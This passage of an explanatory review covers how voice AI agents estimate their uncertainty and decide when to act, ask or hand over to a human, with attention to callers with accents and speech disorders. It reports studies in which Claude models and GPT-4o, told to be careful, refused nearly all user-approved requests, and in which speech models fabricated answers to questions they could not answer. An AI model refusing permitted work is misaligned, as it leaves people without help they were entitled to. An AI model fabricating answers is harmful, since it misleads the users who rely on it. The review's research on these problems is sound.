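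Running the model ten times also keeps a caller waiting. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) found that engineers can often skip the extra runs. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the model's first token, the letter of its chosen option, averaged an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.708 for disagreement among ten samples. This does not contradict Kuan and colleagues, because their probability measure covered the whole answer and so included uncertainty about wording. For free-text answers, semantic entropy and the least certain token did about equally well, at just under 0.70.

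Grace and Wang then removed the recording altogether. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, but the models' average uncertainty rose by only 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their errors became harder to detect. One remedy is to run the model twice, once with the caller's audio and once with silence, and compare the results. If the agent chooses "the fifth" both times, Mrs Hague's voice had little to do with its choice. Versions of this comparison detected errors better than any other method on some tests, but did poorly on others.

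Asking the model whether the audio supported the answer was a weak check here too. The AUROC averaged 0.596, and 0.549 for free text. Showing a model its own uncertainty score and letting it revise its answer lowered accuracy by at least 10 points. Hernandez and colleagues found that confidence scores did help their language model, but they had first trained it on 130,000 examples.

### When the model makes the same mistake every time

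Repeated samples don't help if the model is consistently wrong. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) showed this by playing each system up to 30 seconds of someone reading a factual passage aloud, then giving it a written question. The recordings did not contain the answers to 235 of the 376 questions, although those 235 were written to look answerable.

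The researchers compared a cascade, in which Whisper transcribed the audio for a language model, with Qwen2-Audio, an end-to-end speech model. They asked each system the questions twice, the second time instructing it to say so if the audio did not provide the information.

| Human-read recordings | Cascade | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated an answer, no instruction | 87.2% | 94.0% |
| Fabricated an answer, told it might abstain | 67.7% | 69.8% |
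| Refused an answerable question, told it might abstain | 11.3% | 0.7% |

Even with permission to abstain, both designs made up answers to more than two thirds of the questions that had none.

The team's first experiment had suggested the opposite, that a cascade could detect when what it had heard was not enough to answer a question. That experiment used synthetic speech and a different, smaller set of questions, most of them written by a language model, and the cascade fabricated answers to only 2.5% of the unanswerable ones. To find out why the results differed, the researchers asked each of 214 questions over two recordings of the same passage, one synthetic and one read by a human. With the instruction to abstain, the cascade fabricated answers to 11.1% of the 126 unanswerable questions with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with the human ones. The end-to-end model's rate went from 78.6%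 to 72.2%, a difference that could be chance.

Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the jump to speech recognition, because only the cascade depends on a transcript. With human readers, Whisper wrote "Ontario" for "Monterey", and the cascade also got fewer of the answerable questions right. A language model can detect that an answer is missing from a clean transcript, but when the transcript is garbled it seems to supply one anyway. The cascade therefore became less cautious when its transcripts were worse. If the same happens with accents and slurred speech, a cascade will be least likely to hold back an answer when a caller's speech is hardest for it to transcribe.

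The result also casts doubt on tests that use synthetic callers, as *τ-Voice* does. An agent that holds back correctly with a synthetic customer may not do so with a real one. The size of this difference is unknown for current commercial agents. The comparison used one synthesiser and small open models, and the end-to-end model was two years old.

Next, the researchers tried to predict which unanswerable questions Qwen2-Audio would answer anyway, sampling ten replies to each. For 92% of the questions, all ten replies agreed on whether to answer, and they nearly always gave the same fabrication. That left almost no variation for semantic entropy to measure, and its AUROC was 0.506, about the same as chance.

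A *probe*, a small statistical model that takes as input the intermediate numbers a larger model computes, did better. The researchers recorded these numbers after Qwen2-Audio had processed the recording and the question but before it produced a word, then fitted a regression to predict how many of the ten replies would be fabricated. The AUROC was 0.773, which means that given one question on which the model fabricated and one on which it did not, the probe assigned the higher risk to the first about 77% of the time.

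That figure comes from a small sample. The model held back on only 25 of the 235 questions, so a few different outcomes would change the score, and the 95% interval runs from 0.671 to 0.863. The score was also the best of 16 set-ups, though several others scored between 0.73 and 0.77. Probes are also easy to overrate. When the researchers let questions about the same passage appear in both the training and test data, the score was close to a perfect 1.

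This probe seems to have recognised the kind of question that tends to lead the model to make something up, and probably did not detect poor hearing. It did no better than chance when the researchers restricted it to the part of the model's internal state that corresponds to the audio, and worked only when it could also draw on the question. A probe for Mrs Hague's "fifth" would instead need to be trained on words that a system had misheard from many speakers, and tested on speakers who were not in its training data.

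### Unfamiliar voices

If a recogniser does badly with Mrs Hague because few people in its training data sound like her, an engineer could try to measure directly how much her voice differs from theirs. Speech models convert a recording into a long list of numbers, and recordings that sound alike get similar lists. The distance between a new caller's list and those of the training recordings measures how unfamiliar the voice is.

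Such a measure would help most where token probability is least reliable. Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier research in which neural networks stayed highly confident on material unlike their training data, a problem no technique has fully solved. They also note that confidence scores tend to become less accurate as recognition gets worse. A recogniser's scores are therefore probably least reliable for the people it serves worst.

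But an agent may understand an unfamiliar voice, such as one with a rare accent, perfectly well. If it treats the voice's distance from its training recordings as a sign of error, it will make that caller repeat things needlessly. The distance may also change with a new handset or a heavy cold. And a surgery or shop that buys speech recognition as a service normally has no access to the training recordings needed to measure it.

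*PathBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging how intelligible disordered speech is, includes a measure that avoids the last problem. It uses two recognisers, one for words and one for individual speech sounds. A program converts the words into the sounds they should contain and counts the mismatches with the second recogniser's output. If the first recogniser outputs "fifth" but the second detects an extra syllable after the "f", the agent has reason to doubt the date. The method fails if Mrs Hague's stroke has blurred that syllable so much that neither recogniser detects it. It may also raise false alarms for accents in which people pronounce the right word with different sounds. *PathBench* uses the measure to grade speakers, which is easier than catching single wrong words in a live call.

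### What the caller does next

If the agent says "I've moved it to the fifth" and Mrs Hague answers "No", her answer is better evidence of a mistake than any confidence score. A program can use simple rules to count the times a caller says no, repeats a sentence, or asks for a person. The agent can also check what it heard against records. When a *τ-Voice* agent misheard the letters of an email address, the customer's account did not come up, which was a sign of trouble that did not depend on the recogniser's confidence score. This check would not catch a misheard date that was still valid.

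These signs come late, and only if the caller has a chance to notice the mistake. Mrs Hague cannot correct a date that the agent never reads back, and even if the agent does read it back, she may not hear the difference between "fifth" and "fifteenth" over the telephone. Her correction also has to go through the same recogniser that misheard her. Many callers give up before they correct anything. When the woman in South Yorkshire hung up early, in tears, that was probably the clearest signal the system received.

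People may correct an agent because it misheard them, because it reasoned badly, or because they have changed their minds, so a single correction doesn't show that the agent misheard. A pattern over several calls is better evidence. If three calls from the same number each needed several corrections, and other callers that week had little trouble, the agent has good reason to treat the fourth call differently from the start.

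### Does 0.9 mean the same for everyone?

A confidence score can be calibrated overall but not for people like Mrs Hague. Researchers could test for this by taking recordings from people with different accents and speech disabilities and comparing how accurately the system recognises words from each group of speakers at the same confidence score. Published tests of this kind appear to be very rare, although they would provide the best evidence on whether an agent can know that it is perceiving a particular person badly.

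Researchers already have most of what they need to test whether speech recognisers report low confidence when they mishear people from each demographic group. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that uses word error rates to rank recognisers by accuracy and by how evenly they serve these groups. Researchers would still need to add the recognisers' confidence scores for the same recordings.

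Two studies of disordered speech provide indirect evidence. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026), which draws on recordings of 3,374 people, reports a recogniser's average confidence by severity. It was 0.920 for people without a speech disorder, 0.918 for mild disorders, 0.890 for moderate and 0.811 for severe ones. Confidence fell as severity increased, but not by much. In the comparison by Alsayegh and Masood, commercial services got more than half of the words wrong for people with severe dysarthria, so a calibrated score for such speech would be below 0.5. The size of the mismatch is uncertain because the studies used different speakers and recognisers, and may have calculated their averages over different units. Still, an average of 0.81 would give an agent little reason to suspect that it was getting about half of the words wrong.

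The other clue comes from Hernandez and colleagues, who ran one recogniser on several sets of dysarthric speech. For people with Parkinson's disease speaking spontaneously or giving commands of their own, the word error rate was 9.9%, and the less confident sentences had an average confidence of 0.926. For a set of speakers whose diagnoses included cerebral palsy and ALS, the error rate was slightly higher, at 10.8%, but the less confident sentences also had a higher average confidence, at 0.954. A rule to check any sentence below 0.94 would have worked quite differently for the two sets. The recordings differed in more than diagnosis, so this does not prove that the recogniser is more overconfident about people with cerebral palsy. Hernandez and colleagues also warn that their scores may not be well calibrated across conditions.

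### Noticing trouble without guessing who is calling

An agent could instead start by working out what kind of person is speaking. *Vox-Profile* (2025) is a set of models that estimate a speaker's sex, accent and emotion from their voice. This is useful for research on large collections of recordings. Its developers reached similar conclusions about how well a speech recogniser did with different groups whether they used the speakers' real labels or the predicted ones, since individual mistakes tend to average out.

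An accent or diagnosis label inferred from a single call does not tell an agent whether it is mishearing the caller. *Vox-Profile* describes a specific accent as distinct once its probability reaches 0.5, and as likely at 0.3, so many callers would get the wrong label. Even the right label would be of limited use, because error rates differ widely among people with the same diagnosis.

Guessing can also harm the caller. Mrs Hague rang to move a blood test. If the agent concludes from her voice that she has had a stroke and notes it down, it has created medical information that she did not offer and that may be false. An agent that labels callers by ethnicity could start treating them differently in ways unrelated to hearing them, as some speech models may already do when they give advice.

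Token probabilities, disagreement between samples, a mismatch between two recognisers, corrections and failed look-ups measure how well the system is working, not who the caller is. Measures of the voice itself need more care. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* measures how clearly a person's speech sounds differ from one another, for example "b" from "p". The overall figure tracks how severe the disorder is, but the detailed profile also differs between Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, so it could hint at a diagnosis. An engineer who wants to know only whether speech is hard to recognise should keep the overall figure and discard the profile.

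Developers can look for the people their system serves badly without deciding what those people have in common. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) proposed searching automatically for groups of speakers with high error rates, including groups that share features of the voice that have no name. The developer can then collect more speech of that kind. Such a group may still consist mostly of people with one accent or one illness, and so may a surgery's list of callers with low confidence scores, even if no one recorded why they are on it.

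## When should it act, ask, or hand over to a human?

A 30% chance of having misheard someone is too high when sending a refund, but it may not matter when choosing which leaflet to post. An agent therefore has to weigh its confidence together with how much harm a mistake would cause and whether asking a question or handing over to a human would help.

### Chow's rule

Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should refuse to answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses his rule as the starting point for deciding when an agent should stop. Under the rule, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of λ, between 0 and ½. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, giving it has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should abstain whenever *p* is below 1 − λ.

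Suppose a wrong booking does 100 units of harm and passing the call to a receptionist does 20. The ratio of the two, λ, is then 0.2, and the agent should book only when it is at least 80% sure. The threshold depends only on these two harms, so it is the same for a worse recogniser, whose confidence should fall below it more often.

The rule works only if the probability is accurate. One recogniser's confidence averaged 0.81 on severely disordered speech, which is just above this threshold, but that confidence was probably far too high.

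### Counting the human's mistakes

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed cost, as if every call went equally well once a receptionist took over. Receptionists make mistakes too, and they make more with some callers than with others. *Learning to defer*, a method that Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes this into account. It trains a predictor *f* together with a rule *r*, which is 1 for the cases that go to the human and 0 for the rest. Training minimises the average of

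(1 − *r*(*x*)) · ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *r*(*x*) · (ℓ(*m*(*x*), *y*) + *c*)

Here *x* is the case, *y* the right answer, *m*(*x*) the human's answer, ℓ the loss from any error and *c* the added loss from involving the human. Under the best rule, the agent hands a case over when its own expected loss is greater than the human's plus *c*.

The agent should therefore not always hand over the case it is most uncertain about. Suppose it has a 40% chance of mishearing a man with slurred speech, and a receptionist would have a 35% chance. With the costs above, booking has an expected cost of 40 and handing over has an expected cost of 20 + 35 = 55, so handing over is worse. Now suppose the agent has a 25% chance of mishearing a woman with a strong accent, whom the receptionist would understand perfectly. Booking for her has an expected cost of 25 and handing over costs 20, so the agent should hand over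 her call. A 40% chance of a wrong appointment is still poor service for the man, but he needs a different kind of help from a receptionist on the same telephone line.

No threshold on the agent's own confidence handles both callers correctly. The agent is 60% sure of the man's words and 75% sure of the woman's, so with any threshold high enough for it to hand her over, it would hand him over too. Lin and colleagues also cite Mozannar and Sontag's proof that common methods of training a deferral rule from confidence can miss the best combination of predictor and rule, even with unlimited data.

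Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, similarly conclude that an agent should seek help whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold. They define that value as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. They prove that this policy seeks help least often among those that keep the rate of acting alone when help would have made a difference below a chosen limit. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and household planning, their method sought help much less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it decided for itself, and missed no more of the cases where help mattered.

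An agent finds out whether help would have mattered only when it gets help, so Kiyani and colleagues' method seeks help in a small random share of the cases the agent would otherwise handle alone. A surgery could do the same by having a receptionist check a few of the calls the agent was confident about. Such checks are one of the few ways to discover that a "fifth" with a confidence of 0.97 was wrong.

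### The same doubt about two callers

When an agent can act, ask a question or hand over to a human, the best option may differ between two callers even if the agent is equally unsure about both. In an invented example, the penalty is 100 for a wrong action, 5 for a question and 20 for a handover to a receptionist who makes no errors. The agent has a 30% chance of having misheard the date, so the average penalty for acting at once is 0.3 × 100 = 30.

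Suppose the caller is Mr Nowak, who has a strong Polish accent, but the agent understands his "yes" and "no" well. Only 10% of the errors remain after a question, so the expected loss from asking is 5 + (0.3 × 0.1 × 100) = 8. With Mrs Hague, the agent also mishears her answers and 70% of the errors remain, so the expected loss is 5 + (0.3 × 0.7 × 100) = 26.

| Average cost | Mr Nowak | Mrs Hague |
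|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 30 | 30 |
| Ask, then act | 8 | 26 |
| Hand over | 20 | 20 |

The agent should ask Mr Nowak a question and put Mrs Hague straight through.

If *p* is the chance of mishearing and *s* is the share of errors that remain after the agent asks a question, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 100*ps*. For Mr Nowak, asking is best whenever *p* is above about 6%. For Mrs Hague, asking is best only when *p* is between about 17% and 21%. The agent should act below that range and hand over above it.

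*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on small models that can pass a step to a larger one, proposes a rule like this. The small model acts when the risk of failure is low, makes one limited check when it is moderate, and escalates when it is high. The rule has two thresholds because a check may use far fewer resources than escalating. But an agent that used Mr Nowak's thresholds for Mrs Hague would never hand her over to a human.

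To treat them differently, the agent needs an estimate of *s*, which it can't get from its confidence in the date. It might get one from previous calls, if the surgery records whether asking this caller questions led to correct bookings. There is no such record on a first call, so if the agent asks a question and the answer doesn't settle the matter, that is a good reason to hand over.

Asking a question may not reduce errors, even if the agent hears most answers correctly. Suppose an agent taking a booking hears "fifth", which has a 70% chance of being right. It asks "Is it the fifth?" but mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, 30% of the time. If it hears "yes", the chance that the fifth is right rises to about 84%. If it hears "no", the chance falls to 50%. Averaged over both replies, the chance of a wrong booking is still 30%, so asking helps only if the agent treats "no" as a reason to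 hand over.

Penalties also vary with the caller and the time of day. A question with a penalty of 5 for most people may have a penalty of 15 for someone who finds speaking exhausting. A handover has a higher penalty when the queue is long. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) therefore combined a prediction of whether a call would fail with a model of the queue for human operators. *Complementary Computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007), a later study of receptionists, showed that the decision to transfer a caller depended on both the system's likely competence and how busy the receptionists were.

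If a Monday morning queue raises the penalty for a handover to 30, asking has the lowest penalty for Mrs Hague, at 26. The agent would then question her most on the mornings when she is least likely to reach a person. A surgery can avoid this by moving callers the agent understands poorly to the front of the queue, which lowers the penalty for handing them over.

### When a question makes things worse

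These sums assume that a question never spoils a call that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found that this kind of assumption can be badly wrong. They trained a small model that predicted very well when an agent was about to fail a task (AUROC 0.94). Whenever the model predicted failure, a program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On questions that required several steps of research, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to below 39% with either method, while another's barely changed.

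They explain the result with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention fixes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervening changes the success rate by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so it helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, which put the threshold for *p* at 82%. The agent was failing 89% of the time, so intervening had a small net benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, the warning raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

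Those agents worked in text, so their rates do not apply to telephone calls, but the condition does. Suppose the agent has heard Mrs Hague's date correctly and asks her to confirm it. If it mishears her "yes" and changes the date in 10% of such cases, the cost of asking rises by 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7, from 26 to 33. Asking is then worse than booking the doubtful date without asking. A company could estimate *r* and *d* in a small pilot with people whose speech its system handles badly before it turns on a confirmation question for everyone.

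### Before the step that cannot be undone

To move Mrs Hague's blood test, the agent must book a new date and give up the Tuesday appointment. If the new booking on the fifth is wrong, the agent can cancel it. But once it gives up Tuesday, another patient may take the slot within minutes, and no receptionist can then give it back.

Lin and colleagues explain that deferral is most valuable before such a step because a helper can achieve most while every option is open, and less as the effects of the agent's actions build up. Suppose a receptionist who takes over after the agent has acted can repair only half the harm of a mistake. The expected loss from handing over is then 20 + (0.3 × 50) = 35, compared with 30 for leaving the booking alone. Before the agent acted, the expected loss from handing over was only 20, which made it the best choice.

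Waiting can still be worthwhile, because the caller's next reply may show whether help is needed. The agent can keep gathering evidence until its next step would be irreversible, but then it has to decide whether to get help before going ahead. Even an accurate warning is of little use once the slot has gone. Risk alone is a poor guide to when to step in, because two calls can be equally likely to fail when a quick question would prevent the failure in only one of them. Engineers can make the decision easier by having the agent hold both appointments until someone has confirmed the new date.

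*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested deferral in simulated worlds where one wrong move, such as stepping onto lava, can ruin the task. A small language model proposed each action and passed the decision to a larger model when its uncertainty was above a threshold. Handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the larger model's results. Uncertainty about the proposed action predicted mistakes better than uncertainty about the reasoning before it (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.60, using the measure that worked best for actions). This suggests that a voice agent should measure its uncertainty about the booking it is about to make.

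For one small model on household tasks, most of the gain from deferring steps to GPT-5.2 came from involving a stronger model at all, rather than from choosing the right steps to defer. The small model succeeded 68% of the time alone and 81% when it deferred its most uncertain steps. When it deferred steps at random, at a rate meant to produce about the same number of handovers, it still succeeded 77% of the time.

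### Informed abstention

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that standard tests encourage agents to continue when information is missing, because an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may get none. The paper proposes *informed abstention*, in which the agent pauses before its next action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to obtain it.

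| Trigger | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | The operation requires a detail that nobody has given | Ask for that detail |
| Verification gap | The agent cannot confirm something the next step depends on | Make one limited check, then continue or hand over |
| Authority gap | The step makes a commitment or has a large effect, and the user has not approved it | State the exact action and ask for approval |

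A program outside the model checks for these conditions just before the agent acts, and records the reason for each pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested it with seven models on 144 invented requests about staff records and computer servers. In 120 of them the agent should have stopped, and in the other 24 the user had already supplied and approved everything. Without any policy, the models stopped in 51% to 80% of those 120 cases, compared with 87.5% to 91% with the program.

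Instructing the models to be careful worked less well. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 approved requests with no policy, 1 with the instruction, and 22 with the program. Both Claude models also refused nearly all approved requests when given the instruction. Agents that hold back because of a general instruction may therefore inconvenience many people whom they understand.

The three triggers mostly cover missing information, not misperception. When the agent mishears Mrs Hague, the date field contains "fifth", so there is no specification gap, and a calendar check would confirm that the fifth exists and has a free slot. The approval step could catch the mistake, but only if the agent reads out the date and then correctly hears her object. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian deliberately base the triggers on what the operation requires rather than on the model's general confidence. This makes the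 pauses predictable, but an error that meets every requirement gets through. Lin and colleagues describe the same weakness in confidence estimates based only on an agent's reasoning, which can be sound even when it starts from a misperception.

The definition of a verification gap is broad enough to include misperception, since the booking depends on an unverified assumption about what Mrs Hague said. But the test used written requests, and verification meant checking the state of a server or a record. Engineers could extend the idea by adding the source of each detail to the requirements. An agent that had misheard a caller earlier in the call would then treat a spoken date as unverified until the caller confirmed it on the telephone keypad or a receptionist confirmed it. The scoring would also have to change, because the test counts any second request for confirmation as a failure, and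 a second request may be justified with Mrs Hague.

### Do people hear better than machines?

The worked example assumed that the receptionist makes no errors. People used to make far fewer errors than machines in recognising speech. *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance* (van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken, 1995) compared 30 listeners with three recognisers on 80 newspaper sentences. Native listeners got 2.6% of the words wrong and the machines 12.6%.

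Human listeners have largely lost their advantage over speech recognisers, even for voices that recognisers handle less well. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared current recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners and sometimes better. The results are preliminary, and the conclusions depended partly on which recordings the researchers used.

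In *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (Huisman, 2026), 20 adults each transcribed 40 sentences spoken by children aged 7 to 11. Their word error rate was 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google's telephone recogniser and 18.5% for a research model. With so few sentences, none of these differences was statistically significant. Parents and carers (18.0%) did no better than the other adults (17.2%), so being used to children in general did not help them understand children they had never met.

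People left out many more words than the recognisers did. Huisman suggests that people tend to write nothing when they miss a word, whereas most recognisers write their best guess. On the telephone, this difference could matter more than a few points of word error rate, because a receptionist who has missed the date knows to ask for it, while an agent that has guessed "fifth" may book without asking.

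Listeners in the experiment could not use that knowledge. They heard each short clip once, with no conversation around it, and could not ask the child anything. A receptionist can ask again and can see that Mrs Hague has a test on Tuesday. The results therefore cast doubt on the idea that people hear better, but people may still be better at sorting out misunderstandings. A fairer test would let both receptionists and agents ask questions, then compare their bookings.

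### Choosing who takes over

Handing over to a stranger may not help a person with a severe speech disorder. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) studied one person with severe dysarthria. Human listeners and three off-the-shelf recognisers all had average word error rates above 70% on this person's speech. Recognisers that the researchers fine-tuned on the same person's speech did better than the listeners, but still got more than 23% of the words wrong.

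Knowing the speaker makes a large difference. For *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) worked with a Czech teenager who has severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe. They asked people to transcribe 25 recordings, each one to three words long, and measured the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. This rate can exceed 100% when a transcript contains many extra letters.

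| Listener | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Eight strangers, on average | 118% |
| Four of the teenager's assistants, on average | 71% |
| Recogniser trained on the teenager's speech | 57% |
| Best of the four assistants | 42% |

The best assistant was one of the researchers and had prepared the recordings, so knew what the teenager was likely to say. Family members and experienced carers understand the teenager in person, where they can read lips and check what they have understood. On the telephone, they can't read lips and checking is harder.

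If the receptionist has a chance *h* of mishearing the caller, a handover has an expected loss of 20 + 100*h*. In the worked example, asking Mrs Hague a question has a lower expected loss than handing her over once *h* is above 6%, and so does acting at once when *h* is above 10%. A surgery should therefore consider who takes the call as well as when. The best person may be a receptionist who has spoken to the caller before, or a relative the caller has chosen. For some callers, a text message or a video call would work better than any listener on the telephone. A recogniser trained on the caller's voice could also help, but the Czech one needed about 27 hours of the teenager's recordings. It would therefore make more sense to have one on the caller's own phone than at each organisation they ring.

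Passing the case to a stronger AI model helps only if that model can correct the mistake. *Local or Escalate?* (2026) describes a speech model with a small add-on that uses the model's internal state, just before it starts to speak, to decide whether a more capable model should answer. This gave better answers than using the speech model alone or escalating equally often at random, and less waiting than escalating every time. In a preliminary trial with live users, the benefit was clearest for tasks that needed up-to-date information, which test knowledge more than hearing. To correct a misheard date, the stronger model would need the audio as well as the transcript.

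A receptionist who takes over needs to know what the agent was unsure about. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent weighing several possibilities may have to pass on just one, which the next part of the system then treats as settled. If the receptionist's screen shows only "move to the fifth", the receptionist may complete the wrong booking. The agent should pass on both possible dates, the recording of that sentence, and the questions it has already asked, so Mrs Hague does not have to start again. *Do I Need the Cloud?* advises against automatically sending the whole history with an escalated case, and the receptionist does not need the agent's guesses about Mrs Hague's health.

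## Does one confidence threshold serve everyone equally?

The simplest way to make a voice agent cautious is to set one confidence threshold for all callers and pass every call below it to a receptionist. If the agent tends to be more accurate when it is more confident, this lowers the average error rate. But it can raise the error rate for the callers whom the agent hears worst, and the agent often handles fewer of their calls as a result.

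Suppose 1,000 people ring a surgery. The agent mishears 45 of the 900 callers it generally hears well, and 40 of the 100 it hears badly. With a confidence threshold, it hands over 90 calls from the first group, including 30 that it misheard, and 30 from the second, including 10 that it misheard.

| | Well-heard callers | Badly heard callers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
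| Error rate with no threshold | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Calls the agent still handles | 810 | 70 | 880 |
| Error rate among those calls | 1.9% | 42.9% | 5.1% |

The surgery's overall error rate falls by two fifths, but badly heard callers whose calls stay with the agent are slightly more likely to get a wrong booking than before. The threshold removed a third of the calls from this group that the agent had heard correctly (20 of 60), but only a quarter of those it had misheard (10 of 40). Whenever a threshold removes a larger share of a group's right answers than of its wrong ones, the error rate among the remaining calls rises. Badly heard callers get fewer wrong bookings in total, 30 instead of 40, but handing over 30 of their calls at random would have left only about 28.

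### Confident errors

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this effect in real models. They trained models on five datasets to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, tell land birds from water birds, detect fluid around the lung in X-rays, detect toxic comments, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset contained a misleading clue. For example, doctors usually treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, whom a doctor may not have diagnosed yet.

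The researchers divided each dataset into groups by the right answer and the clue, then raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. But accuracy for the group that started lowest fell on the hair-colour task, and rose at some thresholds and fell at others on the birds, X-rays and comments. It rose steadily only on the sentence pairs, from 65% when the model answered everything to 75% when it answered half, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. The results were similar with two measures of confidence, the probability of the chosen answer and *Monte Carlo dropout*, which involves running the model many times with random parts switched off and checking how consistent its answers are.

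Jones and colleagues also compared each model with an imaginary one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spreads them at random across the groups. In the surgery example, the badly heard callers would then have an error rate of about 28%, compared with 42.9% under the threshold. For the worst group, the real models did substantially worse than the imaginary ones.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues use the *margin*, which combines a model's confidence with whether it was right. Suppose the agent chooses between "fifth" and "fifteenth" and gives its choice a probability *p*. Its confidence is ½ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 1.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 1.7 when *p* is 0.97. The margin is equal to the confidence if the agent is right and to the negative of the confidence if it is wrong. When the agent chooses "fifth" with a probability of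 0.97, the margin is about +1.7 if Mrs Hague said "fifth" and about −1.7 if she said "fifteenth".

The agent knows the size of the margin but not its sign. A threshold of 0.9 therefore removes every call with a margin between −1.1 and +1.1, and keeps the confident errors on the left as well as the confident right answers on the right. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of a group's calls with a margin below *τ*, the group's accuracy at threshold *τ* is

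(1 − *F*(*τ*)) / (*F*(−*τ*) + 1 − *F*(*τ*))

The numerator is the right-hand tail, and the denominator is the sum of both tails. Raising the threshold helps a group only if it removes a larger share of the group's errors than of its correct answers.

Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including the normal bell curve, raising the threshold improves the model's accuracy for a group if it would be right more than half the time without abstaining, and lowers it if it would be right less than half the time. The agent in the surgery example is right for 60% of the badly heard callers, so their margins can't follow such a curve and must be lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors. In the bird and X-ray datasets, the worst groups had such tails, and their accuracy rose and then fell as the threshold went up.

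A threshold can also widen the gap between groups while making every group more accurate. It helps the worst group at least as much as the random comparison does only if that group's calls are much more concentrated at zero margin, the point of complete doubt. They must be more concentrated there by at least the ratio of the two groups' error rates. In the surgery example, the error rates are 40% and 5%, so the badly heard callers' calls would have to be at least eight times as concentrated at zero margin as everyone else's. The condition is harder to meet when the original gap is larger.

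### Does the effect persist?

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) repeated the bird test with three models that match pictures to written descriptions. The birds were described first with just "waterbird" and "landbird", and then with the names of 200 species. The study also tested everyday objects in six settings, such as grass or dim light. The results for OpenAI's CLIP, a model from 2021, were typical.

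| CLIP's error rate, by share of pictures it should answer | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, two-word choice: all pictures | 27.9% | 26.0% | 24.6% |
| Birds, two-word choice: worst group | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Birds, species names: all pictures | 12.6% | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Birds, species names: worst group | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| Everyday objects: all pictures | 11.4% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
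| Everyday objects: worst setting | 18.0% | 11.3% | 6.6% |

With the two-word choice, the model was wrong more than half the time for the worst group, and abstaining more made this worse. With the species names, the same model was right most of the time for every group on the same photographs, and abstaining helped them all. The other two models showed the same pattern, as the theory predicts. Even with the species names, the worst group's error rate rose from 2.4 to 3.5 times the average. The groups are defined by picture background, and Sahoo and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about people from them.

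With newer and more accurate models, the inequality is mainly in coverage, the share of requests a model acts on. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. The models had to identify what users wanted in 1,000 written requests to a digital assistant, each in 51 languages, and acted only when their chosen option had a probability of at least 0.9. OpenAI's model acted on 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It correctly identified the request "hey siri what's the time" in all three languages, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so it would have passed the Swahili and Javanese speakers to a person unnecessarily.

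All three models had lower coverage, meaning they handled a smaller share of requests, in each of the other 50 languages than in English. Some of this gap is reasonable, because a model that is right less often in Swahili should also be less confident in Swahili. But when Yao and colleagues adjusted the figures as if every language had the same accuracy, coverage in English was still 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points higher than in the average language. Standard calibration figures didn't reveal the problem. For OpenAI's model, calibration error showed no detectable difference between English and any other language, even though coverage was up to 32 points lower in other languages.

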